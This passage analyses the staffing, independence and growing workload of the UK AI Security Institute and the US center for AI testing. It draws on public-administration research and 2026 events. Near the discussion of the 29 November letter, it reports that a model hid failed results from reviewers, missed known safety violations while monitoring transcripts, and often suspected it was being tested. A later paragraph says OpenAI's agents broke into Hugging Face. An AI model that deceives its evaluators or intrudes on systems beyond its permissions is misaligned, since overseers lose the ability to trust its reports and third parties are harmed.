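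The actual cuts were much smaller. On 3 March the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST. Axios (2025) reported that 42 of them worked in the offices that carried out the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law to subsidize American chip factories, and that the dismissals included no technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gave the same total but described the 42 as people NIST had hired under that law's special provisions for experts. The 42 may fit both descriptions.

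So the institute's testers almost certainly kept their jobs. The remaining 31 people could have included some of its administrative or policy staff, since neither report says where they worked. The forecast that the cuts would gut the institute was wrong, but it may still have done some damage by prompting researchers to look for other jobs, which the best ones find soonest.

A fixed-term contract that a government respects can be worth more to an employee than a permanent post it may abolish. The British experts on two-year contracts formally had less job security than these American recruits, but in early 2025 they were probably more secure in practice, because nobody was threatening to end their contracts early.

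### When learning the job is worth it

Job security also affects how much people learn. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) uses a mathematical model to explain why officials make the effort to become experts when their expertise is worth less outside government.

The model has two players, a legislature and an official, and covers two periods. In each period the legislature sets the official's discretion, which is how far the official may move policy from a default. The result also depends on events that nobody controls. An official who has made the effort to become an expert can see those events and adjust policy to them, while other officials have to guess. After the first period, the official chooses whether to stay or leave for a private employer that pays more. An official who wants to stay keeps the job with some probability, which represents job security.

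Gailmard and Patty call officials who care about policy "zealots" and those who care only about material rewards "slackers". Slackers never make the effort to learn, because expertise brings them nothing, and they leave as soon as they can earn more elsewhere. Zealots will learn if they expect to use their expertise. The legislature grants discretion when it knows officials are experts, and none when it expects them to remain ignorant. Influence over policy thus rewards expertise as higher pay would in a company.

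The legislature therefore has only two possible outcomes. Either nobody develops expertise and everybody soon leaves, or zealots become experts, stay, and pull policy some way towards their own views. People without policy views of their own never become experts, because they have no reason to learn.

A simplified example shows how an official's expectations affect the decision to build expertise. Suppose a tester could spend months learning how the government's secret weapons research works and how ministers use test results. This takes 40 units of effort, and the knowledge is worth 60 units to the tester if they stay in post with discretion, and nothing otherwise. If *p* is the chance of staying with discretion, the expected benefit is 60 × *p*, so learning is worthwhile only when *p* is above two thirds.

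Learning is worthwhile for a tester only if the chance of both keeping the post and having discretion in it is high enough. A tester with an 80 percent chance of keeping the post, and an 80 percent chance of still having discretion in it, has a 64 percent chance of both, which is slightly too low. A permanent contract might raise the chance of keeping the post to 95 percent, which would bring the combined chance to 76 percent and make learning worthwhile. But if ministers start interfering and the chance of keeping discretion falls to 65 percent, the combined chance drops to about 62 percent, which is too low even with the permanent contract.

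Lower pay raises the required chance further. If the private salary the tester gives up is worth 10 units, staying brings a net benefit of 50, and the required chance rises to 80 percent. If it is worth 20 units, the tester can at best break even, and only with complete security.

Gailmard and Patty limit their argument to expertise that loses at least part of its value when the official leaves. People acquire general skills anyway, because developers will pay for them. Much of what an AI tester learns, such as how to attack a model's safeguards, is general. Suppose the tester keeps half of the 60 units after leaving and there is no pay gap. Learning is then worthwhile when the chance of staying is above one third. Short contracts should therefore do little harm to a tester's technical skills, but they discourage staff from learning how the government works and what secret information it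 has about weapons, knowledge that a state institute can offer and an outside company cannot.

Staff with portable skills can also leave more easily. In a related model, Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) found that the policies that keep committed experts are quite different when private employers value what those experts have learned. An AI institute would probably lose more people if it copied the career structure of a tax office, where staff have knowledge that is harder to sell.

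In Gailmard and Patty's model, a zealot is also less likely to stay when zealots are common, because somebody else who cares will do the work. The British institute looks for "mission-first owners", according to its careers page. Its staff may therefore find it easier to leave for a developer, because they trust the colleagues they leave behind.

The model is theoretical and contains no data on real agencies. It also assumes that the government cannot reward expertise with money, though the British institute's technical allowance does so to some extent. Its most useful point for an AI institute is that permanent contracts are not enough, because staff also need to believe that their findings will still matter in a few years.

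### Who leaves after an election

If discretion matters to experts, some should leave when a new government takes it away. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (*Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government*, 2021) looked for such departures among more than three million American federal employees between 1988 and 2011, excluding political appointees and employees of the defense departments. They estimated each person's chance of leaving in a given year, allowing for age, occupation, agency, length of service and local unemployment.

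Most civil servants stayed when a new administration took office, but departures rose among the roughly 7,000 career senior executives who work directly below a president's appointees. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016), a working paper revised in 2019, reports that about 7.7 percent of these executives left in an ordinary year. In the first year of a new administration, 9.3 percent left, an increase of about 110 people.

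The effect was larger where several pressures combined. About 19.8 percent of senior executives would normally leave within three years if their agency was high on the president's agenda and shared the president's politics. The figure rose by 6.1 percentage points, or nearly a third, to about 25.9 percent if the agency was low on a new president's agenda and did not share the new president's politics. Changes of president had almost no effect on departures at lower levels. Mid-level professionals were slightly more likely to stay in the first year, perhaps because they hoped to get the jobs their superiors had left.

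In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu used records from 1997 to 2019 and found a strong political cycle among political appointees but none in the civil service. Their results may be consistent with those of Bolton and colleagues. Senior executives made up only 0.6 percent of the yearly records that Bolton and colleagues examined, so even a clear effect among them would hardly show in an average for the whole civil service.

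Both studies suggest that an election alone would not cause most of an AI institute's staff to leave. Its directors and research heads, who deal with ministers, are more likely to leave than its engineers. Bolton and colleagues also found that people left less often when their field featured more in the president's yearly address to Congress, and few subjects now get more political attention than AI.

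There are two reasons to expect higher turnover at an AI institute than these studies found. Most of the employees studied had no private employer offering to double their salary. The data also end before 2025, when the White House set out to shrink the civil service. Policy changes under a new president give some senior officials a reason to leave, but dismissals of probationary staff affect people at every level.

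### What a permanent post adds

Institutes get more out of recruits who stay longer. An institute with 100 technical staff has to replace 50 of them every year if they stay for two years on average, but only 25 if they stay for four. If each recruit needs six months to become fully useful, learning takes up a quarter of a two-year stay but only an eighth of a four-year stay. Staff who stay longer also help to preserve knowledge of how earlier tests worked.

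The need for security clearance may be the strongest practical argument for longer posts. Britain's AI Security Institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. But according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the two lower levels of national security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A specialist who moved to London for a 24-month post would typically qualify for the lower levels just as the contract ended. Not every post requires vetting, but work on weapons often does. With only short contracts, the institute would have to fill vetted posts with people it could clear in time, who might not be the best candidates.

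Becoming permanent also makes recruitment harder. An open competition takes longer than the week or so that developers' recruits are used to, and the rule on ranking candidates gives managers less freedom to hire someone unusual. The institute's hiring is already fairly slow. Its advertisement for the misuse team listed up to six stages, from a first assessment to an interview with senior leaders, and some of this is needed for the Commission to trust its hiring. Pay is also a difficulty, because a high salary for one permanent employee gives others in government a reason to ask for the same.

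Secure jobs may also attract more cautious people. Someone who takes a two-year post at half the private salary, with no promise of a job afterwards, probably cares a lot about the work. A permanent post at the same salary will also appeal to people who mainly want a safe job and a good pension, and recruiters cannot easily tell the two groups apart. This fits Anthony Downs's argument about ageing offices, though nobody has measured it at an AI institute. Gailmard and Patty's model supports the opposite expectation, because job security gives committed people more reason to learn and stay. Their result depends on private employers paying more, which draws away people who care only about money. That condition clearly holds for technical staff in AI, so the risk of attracting cautious people is greater in management and administration, where government pay is closer to the market.

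The institute could get some benefits of both permanent and temporary staff by combining them. Permanent staff might handle clearances, records and relations with ministers, while researchers join for a few years at a time. The US Digital Service did something similar, with terms of up to four years. Four-year terms would suit AI testing better than two-year terms because they leave more time for useful work after vetting.

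### Traffic with the developers

People have moved between AI developers and the institutes from the start. The British institute's advertisements mention colleagues who previously worked at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One of them, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI and rose to lead the institute's technical work. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also advise the government's new AI Taskforce on security.

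Movement out of the institutes is harder to trace. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. The British institute, barely three years old, has already replaced two of its most senior scientists. Its careers page now lists Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, as its former chief scientist, and Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as its former research director.

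Testers who leave government for an AI developer can still contribute to AI safety. They know what government evaluators look for and may find the same faults before a model reaches them. People who move from a developer into government know how companies build and protect their models, which outsiders would take years to work out. But a tester who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to go easy on its models, and low public pay strengthens that reason because the new job would bring a bigger raise.

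Neither institute appears to publish the share of its technical staff who leave each year. The clearest sign of strain is the AI Security Institute's *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, a mid-2026 advertisement for a £44,620 job working on pay and retention. It calls these "top priorities" for the institute's director and chief technical officer, though managers may worry about retention before many people have left. In June, the institute's advertisement for a new director asked candidates to agree to stay for at least three years, but described this as a non-binding expectation.

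Better evidence should start to appear in 2027, as the first of the 15 two-year appointments end. The Commission publishes the exceptions it approves for highly paid staff, so its lists should show who has received an extension. They won't show whether the others won permanent posts or left, so the institute would have to publish those figures itself.

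## Independence from ministers, companies and host departments

Experts have less reason to stay at an institute if someone else decides who may see their findings. Outsiders also have less reason to trust those findings if they don't know who could have changed or suppressed them. Calling an institute "independent" doesn't make this clear, because an institute can be free to criticize a developer but not a minister.

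How much independence an institute should have also depends on the decision. Ministers have a fair claim to influence what it tests, since they fund it and answer to voters, but not what the tests find. Their role in publication is harder to judge, because some results would help an attacker.

Formal independence is legal or rule-based protection from outside direction. Actual independence is the freedom an organization has in practice to choose its work, reach its findings and publish them. Neither AI institute has much formal independence, so it matters whether actual independence can exist without it.

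### How much the law protects

In *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007), Martino Maggetti compared the formal and actual independence of 16 West European regulators. He scored each agency's formal independence from 0 to 1, using an index that covers the rules on its head and board, its relations with government and parliament, its finances and organization, and its powers. To measure actual independence, he surveyed the agencies about their contact with politicians and regulated companies, outside influence on their budgets and decisions, and how often people moved between the agencies, politics and those companies. He scored independence from politicians separately from independence from companies.

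Maggetti found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. An agency's age, the number of political actors who could block a change, and its ties to other European regulators had more effect. By his method, formal independence is necessary if no agency scores higher for independence in practice than in law, and sufficient if none scores lower, with a few exceptions allowed. A regulator that scored 0.3 in law and 0.7 in practice would count against necessity, and one that scored 0.8 in law and 0.4 in practice would count against sufficiency.

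Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop reached a more favorable conclusion about legal protections in *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013). Agencies with more formal independence also had more actual independence, and the link was stronger in countries with a stronger rule of law. They measured actual independence by whether agency heads left soon after a new government arrived, since those heads may have been pushed out. This measure is cruder than a survey, but it doesn't depend on officials' opinions of their own freedom.

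The two studies can both be right. A statute may improve an agency's chances even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for success.

Legal independence can also shift political pressure to appointments, because politicians who cannot give an agency orders have a stronger reason to choose its leaders carefully. In *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (2016), Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik studied more than 700 senior appointments at West European regulators. People with ties to a governing party were more likely to get top jobs at agencies with more legal independence.

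All three studies concern regulators, which can fine companies or refuse them licenses. The AI institutes can do neither, but politicians and companies still have a reason to interfere with them, because an institute's findings can embarrass a company or contradict a minister.

### The accident board

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, is a closer comparison than a regulator because it has no power to change the practices it criticizes. Congress created the board in 1967 and attached it to the new Department of Transportation. The department also contained the aircraft regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose decisions the board often had to examine.

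In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Ontario. The pilots landed safely, and the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor. The FAA let the manufacturer make improvements under an informal agreement instead of ordering them. In March 1974 the same kind of failure brought down another DC-10 near Paris and killed 346 people.

Congress separated the board from the department in the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974. The act declares that no agency can do this work properly unless it is "totally separate and independent" from every other part of government. The board left the department in April 1975. Its legal protections show how little the AI institutes have:

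| Subject | Accident board | UK institute | US center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Five members with five-year terms; the act limits the president's grounds for dismissal | A director whom the government appoints as a civil servant | A director whom the administration can remove at will |
| Budget | The board sends its request to Congress and the president at the same time | Ministers decide | Congress decides, through NIST's budget |
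| Evidence | The board can issue subpoenas | Developers choose what to share | Developers choose what to share |
| Publication | The law requires public reports | Ministers could stop it | The administration has stopped it |
| Response to findings | The transport secretary must answer recommendations within 90 days | Nobody has to answer | Nobody has to answer |

The duty to answer recommendations may be the cleverest of these rules. The transport secretary still makes the decision, but must either accept a recommendation or reject it in writing.

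These protections have limits. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed a board member, Alvin Brown, before Brown's term ended. But the board could still criticize government agencies. In January 2026 it blamed the FAA's placement of a helicopter route for a midair collision over Washington that killed 67 people.

An AI institute could not copy the whole arrangement, because it needs a developer's help to test a model before release. Investigators can examine wreckage where it fell, and a company cannot withhold it from an investigator with a subpoena.

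### Reputation as protection

In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), a history of American departments between 1862 and 1928, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter offers an explanation of how agencies gain freedom that no law gives them. He calls an agency autonomous when politicians defer to it even though they would have preferred something else, so agreement between an agency and a minister is not evidence of autonomy.

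Carpenter argues that an independent agency needs aims of its own, the ability to do something valuable that others cannot, and a reputation among groups that politicians don't control. The Post Office won support from farmers, reformers and businesses for rural deliveries and parcel post. The Department of Agriculture built similar support for its scientists. The Interior Department had a comparable legal position but gained much less freedom because it lacked such a reputation.

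His later book, *Reputation and Power* (2010), applies the idea to the Food and Drug Administration. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer there, began reviewing an application to sell the sedative thalidomide. She refused to approve it and kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety. Doctors then discovered that the drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. The public learned of Kelsey's refusal in 1962, and Congress gave the agency stronger powers within months.

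Britain's AI Security Institute has something like this ability, since developers list faults it found. It would find it harder to win the kind of public following the FDA gained, because people rarely hear about a dangerous capability that a developer quietly fixed. Much of the evidence is also secret. The institute acknowledges that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives because the work is sensitive.

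A testing body that doesn't publish can impress developers and the officials with access to its reports, but not the scientists, journalists and legislators who might defend it in a dispute. An administration that stops an institute from publishing therefore keeps information from the public and also removes a source of the institute's future independence.

### Washington's control of the US center

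The US center lost two directors and its public voice within four months. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became its director in April 2026, but the White House removed Burns after four days. Transformer attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

The administration could have defended removing Burns as a way to keep the center independent of companies, since a director who had recently worked for one developer would have been judging that company's models and its rivals'. But Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, remained head of AI safety at the center, so the administration was not applying a general rule against people from developers. A conflict-of-interest policy could have kept Burns in the job but out of decisions about Anthropic.

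In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The department gave no explanation, according to Transformer.

The halt to publication in June had a clearer official purpose. On 2 June Trump signed an order on AI innovation and security that made part of model testing classified. According to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency were to run a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. They would also decide which models it covered, and the NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the center because of growing concerns about national security.

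Those concerns deserve some weight. A detailed account of how a model broke into a computer system could help someone repeat the attack, and criminals could use a public score to choose a model. But these risks are a better reason to keep some reports secret, or to remove details from them, than to end the whole series.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, made a similar point on 26 June. He supported the NSA's role and wanted it to work with the center. He asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible", because open findings help researchers and companies improve their own tests. He also cited the center's public reports on DeepSeek, in which it had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in Chinese models.

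Budd's objection is evidence that the center had begun to build the kind of reputation Carpenter describes, because a senator from the president's own party was defending it based on work he could read. His defense did not succeed. Members of Congress asked about the missing reports again in August, and in November ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the center was still not publishing.

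Despite the halt, Scale AI in October released DualChem, the chemistry test that grew out of its agreement with the center. A partner can therefore publish joint work while the government withholds its own assessments, which helps researchers but leaves a company to decide what the public learns.

Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns, resigned in July, soon after a dispute. The timing does not show that the dispute caused his resignation. The head of NIST has since also served as the center's acting director. Someone who holds both jobs has less time to argue with the White House and less reason to risk a quarrel that could also harm NIST.

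In October Reuters reported that officials from the center would move to the White House. By 8 November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that officials would soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the arrangement could bring the center more attention and money.

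The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. It said in a statement that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and it promised continued American leadership in the technology. The statement did not explain why a Commerce Department center should report to the president's staff.

The informality is itself a problem. If the president formally moved the center, Congress could read the order and ask who was now responsible for the center's findings. An informal request leaves the Commerce Secretary officially responsible, while someone else may see the results first. But the president's staff may only want expert advice quickly, and every president is entitled to that.

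No public evidence shows that anyone in the administration has altered a finding. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer in mid-2026 that its testing and research were continuing as before. The center seems to have lost the freedom to tell the public about its conclusions but kept much of its freedom to reach them. While its reports stay secret, outsiders have no way to notice if it loses that freedom as well.

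### The British institute's place beside the Prime Minister

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister at the time, traced the British institute's origin to a 2023 Downing Street meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They told him that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Both ministers and developers were therefore close to the institute from the start.

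Being placed beside the AI Taskforce, which promotes the use of AI, puts more pressure on the institute's choice of work than on its results. Repeated requests for help with the taskforce's own projects can steer the institute's work without anyone asking for a false finding. A warning that could delay a popular AI service would also embarrass colleagues.

Jade Leung's career shows how closely the institute and its political sponsors are connected. In May 2026 Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and an AI adviser to Keir Starmer, then prime minister. In September Leung became the institute's vice-chair and began advising the AI Taskforce on security. The British government did not have to treat these roles as a conflict, because security advice is meant to make the taskforce more careful. Someone with both jobs can warn the taskforce before it buys a dangerous model.

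The vice-chair's two jobs would conflict if the institute later had to judge a decision on which the vice-chair had advised. Accident investigators avoid this conflict by taking no part in decisions they might have to examine. The institute could take a simpler approach and have someone other than the vice-chair approve the findings in such cases.

Parliament had more trouble reaching the institute than ministers did. On 7 September Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete. The committee had asked for a meeting in July as part of an inquiry into AI and work, but the institute had only just replied, proposing a date when members would be away for the party conferences. Byrne (2026) wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

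The delay has an innocent explanation, since Britain changed its prime minister that July and the institute's department ceased to exist soon afterwards. But Byrne sent a copy of the complaint to the minister for AI, which reflects the institute's legal position, because civil servants who speak to a parliamentary committee do so on behalf of ministers. Britain's National Audit Office works for Parliament, and its head is an officer of the House of Commons, so auditors can criticize a department in public without asking its permission.

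### The letter of 29 November

The strongest public sign of the institute's independence is a four-page letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. They warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement.

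Some of the evidence came from the companies. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development led by AI rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. The institute depends on developers for such figures as well as for models, and would struggle to get them any other way.

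The institute also used its own measurements, which had shown that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, the doubling time had fallen below five months. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, adds that the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. If task length kept doubling every five months, it would grow more than fivefold in a year, compared with just under threefold at eight months.

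The directors believed, though they were still "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also wrote that developers had no known way to make a model act consistently as intended.

Faisal reports that the institute also caught OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hiding failed results from reviewers. When the model had to check transcripts for known safety violations, it missed them in 19 percent of cases, and in 51 percent when it could also read the chain of thought (a model's written reasoning). In 85 percent of runs, it suspected that someone was testing it. OpenAI supplies models to the institute voluntarily, so publishing these findings carried some risk of losing access.

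The letter is weaker evidence of independence from ministers. The transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, shows that Burnham received it on a Sunday and read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day. The Prime Minister's Office announced that Burnham had asked the institute to publish it that afternoon, and Downing Street put it online minutes later. Burnham was launching a plan for an international agreement on AI, which the letter supported very well.

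That agreement cannot show autonomy as Carpenter defines it. A convenient letter can still be honest. The directors kept their doubts in the sentence Burnham was most likely to quote, and Burnham read the doubts aloud. Critics of the government's preference for voluntary testing also got a good argument from the letter. But nobody yet knows what would happen to a letter that a prime minister did not want to read out.

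An older British case suggests that establishing a body by statute may not protect its chair from dismissal by a minister. David Nutt chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which Parliament had established by statute in 1971. In October 2009 Nutt argued publicly that alcohol and tobacco were more harmful than cannabis, ecstasy and LSD. Alan Johnson, the home secretary, dismissed him, saying that an adviser could not also campaign against government policy. Several members of the council resigned in protest.

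Johnson's argument was reasonable if Nutt had been campaigning, but Nutt thought he was explaining scientific evidence. An AI institute could easily have the same dispute. A worried scientist may see little difference between reporting that current safety methods are inadequate, which is a finding, and saying that the government should delay a model, which is policy advice. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow.

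### What developers can withhold

Developers can limit an institute's independence without making any demands of it, because it cannot study a model it does not have. The British institute lost access to new American models for 17 days in September 2026, which showed how quickly this can happen. The White House had requested that the models be withheld, so making the institute more independent of British ministers would not have prevented the loss.

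According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham in the Commons about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. A company that withholds a model because its own government asked is not necessarily trying to escape scrutiny, but the institute still cannot test the model.

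The interruption could happen again. The Trump administration has not published its framework for reviewing new models, so, as *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out, outsiders don't know whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A British institute that angered the administration or got in the way of an American review could lose access even if no developer had complained about it.

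Companies also have legitimate objections to how institutes test. Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to the British institute but criticized the lack of common standards between it and its American counterpart. Different methods can make results impossible to compare, and repeated tests take up developers' time. Agreed standards would help with both problems, but a developer that helps write them can steer the tests away from its model's weaknesses.

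Independence also depends on who controls publication. At the November hearing, Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions protect trade secrets or security measures, and an evaluator should respect those. But readers of the redacted report cannot tell whether the missing passages contained secrets or criticism. An institute could reduce this problem by agreeing before a test what kinds of detail a company may remove, and by stating how much the company removed.

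People who move between government and companies carry influence in both directions. In a committee letter published by UK Parliament, the writer was concerned that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister and the chair of the research agency ARIA, had taken a global lobbying role. The writer also asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Clifford's move means that a company can hire someone who knows how ministers think about AI, though it does not show that the British institute has favored anyone. Maggetti counted such moves when he measured independence.

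Judging by the public record, the British institute has been quite free to reach its own findings about companies. Its letter about GPT-6.2 Astra was blunt, and developers list its discoveries in their own documents. It has less freedom over what it tests, because companies and the American government decide what it can test.

### Whether closeness buys influence

Supporters of the British taskforce wanted it close to political power from the start. To strengthen the taskforce, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, recommended that it report directly to the prime minister. The usual objection is that an institute loses independence as it gains this kind of influence. If that were always so, bodies further from political leaders would have more freedom and less influence than those close to them.

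The US center is an exception, because the White House removed its director and stopped its reports in the spring of 2026 even though the center was inside a standards agency, several steps from the president. That distance did reduce its influence. Fall, then the center's director, was reportedly briefed on what Anthropic's blocked technology could do, and the center's staff seem to have tested it days before the government acted. Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among people with access to the president.

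The part of the claim about influence fits the British institute better. Shortly before Burnham took office, Manthorpe wrote in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for the next prime minister. By the end of November, Burnham had promised to put AI at the top of Britain's agenda for the G20. He credited the institute and called it "a global asset".

The institute helped to describe the danger, but other events could explain much of that change. Attackers had disrupted the work and pensions department the week before, probably with the help of AI tools. Byrne's committee had just published its own report, and Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the institute's letter. The Straits Times reported that Burnham found it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since July.

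Ministers accepted the institute's account of the problem, but the institute had less influence over the remedy. Burnham's principles for an international agreement included checks by independent experts, who might work inside AI companies. Within a week, his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing in Britain. Such testing would have made the institute less dependent on developers.

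The accident board is the clearest exception to the supposed trade-off between independence and influence. It is legally separate from the department it criticizes and cannot force anyone to follow its advice, but it says that more than 80 percent of its recommendations have led to action. That figure is the board's own count, and some recommendations ask for easy changes. Still, decades of public reports and the transport secretary's duty to reply have given the board influence that does not depend on good relations with a minister.

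A young institute seems to get heard faster by being close to political leaders than by building a reputation. How much independence it loses this way depends heavily on whether it can publish without permission. A body next to the prime minister that could release unwelcome findings would have both access and a way to build a reputation. The House bill would let the American center's director decide whether to publish test results, but a director whom the White House can remove in four days would need considerable courage to use that power.

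## Scope creep: how an institute acquires more tasks

Ministers who trust an institute's advice tend to give it more to do. Britain's institute originally planned to test models, do basic research and share what it learned. By the end of 2026 it was also paying for other people's research, working with the Home Office on crime and preparing to publish details of international standards.

Scope creep is the addition of tasks to an organization's work, whether or not its stated purpose changes. Scope creep and mission drift can each happen without the other. If an institute that tests for cyberattacks also began testing for fraud, its scope would grow but its purpose would stay the same. If it ran the same tests but started picking out results that flattered domestic companies, that would be mission drift without any new task.

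Some additions are sensible growth. A new task is justified if it serves the institute's purpose and brings enough people and money to keep the older work going. Officials easily overlook the need for staff because each request is usually small. If an institute with 100 technical staff accepts ten requests that each need three people, it has committed 30 of its staff and cut its testing by almost a third, which nobody would have proposed as a single decision.

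### Where new tasks come from

A crisis is the most obvious source of new tasks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government drew almost every civil agency into the fight against terrorism, and Zaring and Baylis argue in *Sending the Bureaucracy to War* (2007) that this changed the agencies for the worse. A minister in a crisis needs people who can start at once, so a team that already has clearances, computers and a budget is much more attractive than one the minister would have to recruit.

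Tasks also go to whoever has the rare skills. Ian Hogarth recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the science department employed one AI researcher when he became chair of the British taskforce in June 2023. Eleven months later the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, so any official with a hard question about AI knew where to send it. Each request makes sense by itself, since training a second team would cost more and take longer.

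Legislatures can widen a program without changing its purpose. American disaster relief at first went only to state and local governments, according to the Rockefeller Institute. Congress later extended it to households and some nonprofits, and it now covers funeral costs, crisis counseling and legal services. All of this helps disaster victims, so it is hard to say where Congress should have stopped.

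Agency heads may also want more tasks. The economist William Niskanen argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that officials try to enlarge their budgets because their pay, prestige and power tend to grow with the budget. A new task gives them a good reason to ask for money. It can also win the agency an ally, as the Tennessee Valley Authority's farm program did. A department that relies on an institute will defend it when the Treasury looks for savings.

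James Q. Wilson thought this picture of empire-building officials was largely wrong. In *Bureaucracy*, he argued that agency heads often care more about autonomy than size, and refuse tasks that would bring them rivals or critics, or that their staff would do badly. As FBI director, J. Edgar Hoover kept the bureau out of drug enforcement for decades. The work would have brought more agents and money, but he feared that drug dealers' bribes would corrupt his agents. The FBI took on drug cases only in 1982, ten years after his death.

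By Wilson's reasoning, the head of an AI institute should welcome tests for a new kind of cyberattack but try to avoid judging the political slant of chatbots, because any result would anger somebody. Refusing a task takes political strength, which Hoover had because his agency was famous and he had powerful friends in Congress. A director whom the White House can remove after four days cannot easily turn down its requests, and a British civil servant can do little more than warn a minister about the cost.

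### Ten units of effort

More tasks can damage an institute even if its staff work as hard as before, because staff may put their effort into work that others can see. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled this problem mathematically in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, starting with a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents worried that they would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

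In the version of the model that best fits an institute, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and how pleasant or tiring the work is depends only on the total effort. The worker enjoys the job up to a point and will do that much for a fixed wage. The employer can measure only one of the tasks, but the whole job is worth nothing if the other is left undone.

Suppose the staff of an AI institute willingly supply ten units of effort, spending *h* units looking for unexpected hazards and *r* units delivering reports. Suppose also that the value of their work to the public is *h* × (*r* + 2). Reports are then worthless if nobody has looked for hazards, but looking for hazards has some value even without reports, because staff can telephone the minister about what they find.

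| Effort on hazards | Effort on reports | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 6 | 4 | 36 |
| 3 | 7 | 27 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 |

With fixed salaries, the staff don't mind how they divide their ten units of work, so they follow the director's request for six on hazards and four on reports. Ministers then offer a small bonus for each unit of reporting, because they can count reports but not the hazards that nobody has found. Moving a unit from hazards to reports takes no extra effort and earns the staff the bonus, so they move all six. They may also add an eleventh unit, since the bonus makes extra work worthwhile. The institute publishes more, but the value of its work falls from 36 to zero.

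Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that under these conditions the best contract pays a fixed wage and offers no reward for the measured task, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. Flat government salaries, which make it hard to recruit AI researchers, may therefore help protect the part of their work that nobody can measure.

The fall to zero depends on the assumption that every unit spent on one task can replace a unit spent on the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out a more general case, in which the tasks can compete less sharply or even help each other. If the employer can measure reporting perfectly, the best reward for a unit of it is:

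reward = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × *d*

Here *B*₁ is the value of one more unit of reporting, *B*₂ is the value of one more unit of hazard-hunting, and *d* is the amount of hazard-hunting that each extra unit of reporting displaces. Suppose *B*₁ is 3 and *B*₂ is 5. If *d* is 0.4, the best reward is 3 − (0.4 × 5) = 1. If *d* is 0.6, the best reward is zero. But if writing a report makes staff notice things they had missed, *d* might be −0.2, and the best reward rises to 4. When the measure is unreliable and staff dislike risk, the best reward is closer to zero.

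The value of *d* matters just as much when a minister proposes a new task. Testing a model's hacking skills may reveal hazards that nobody had asked about, while organizing a conference almost certainly won't.

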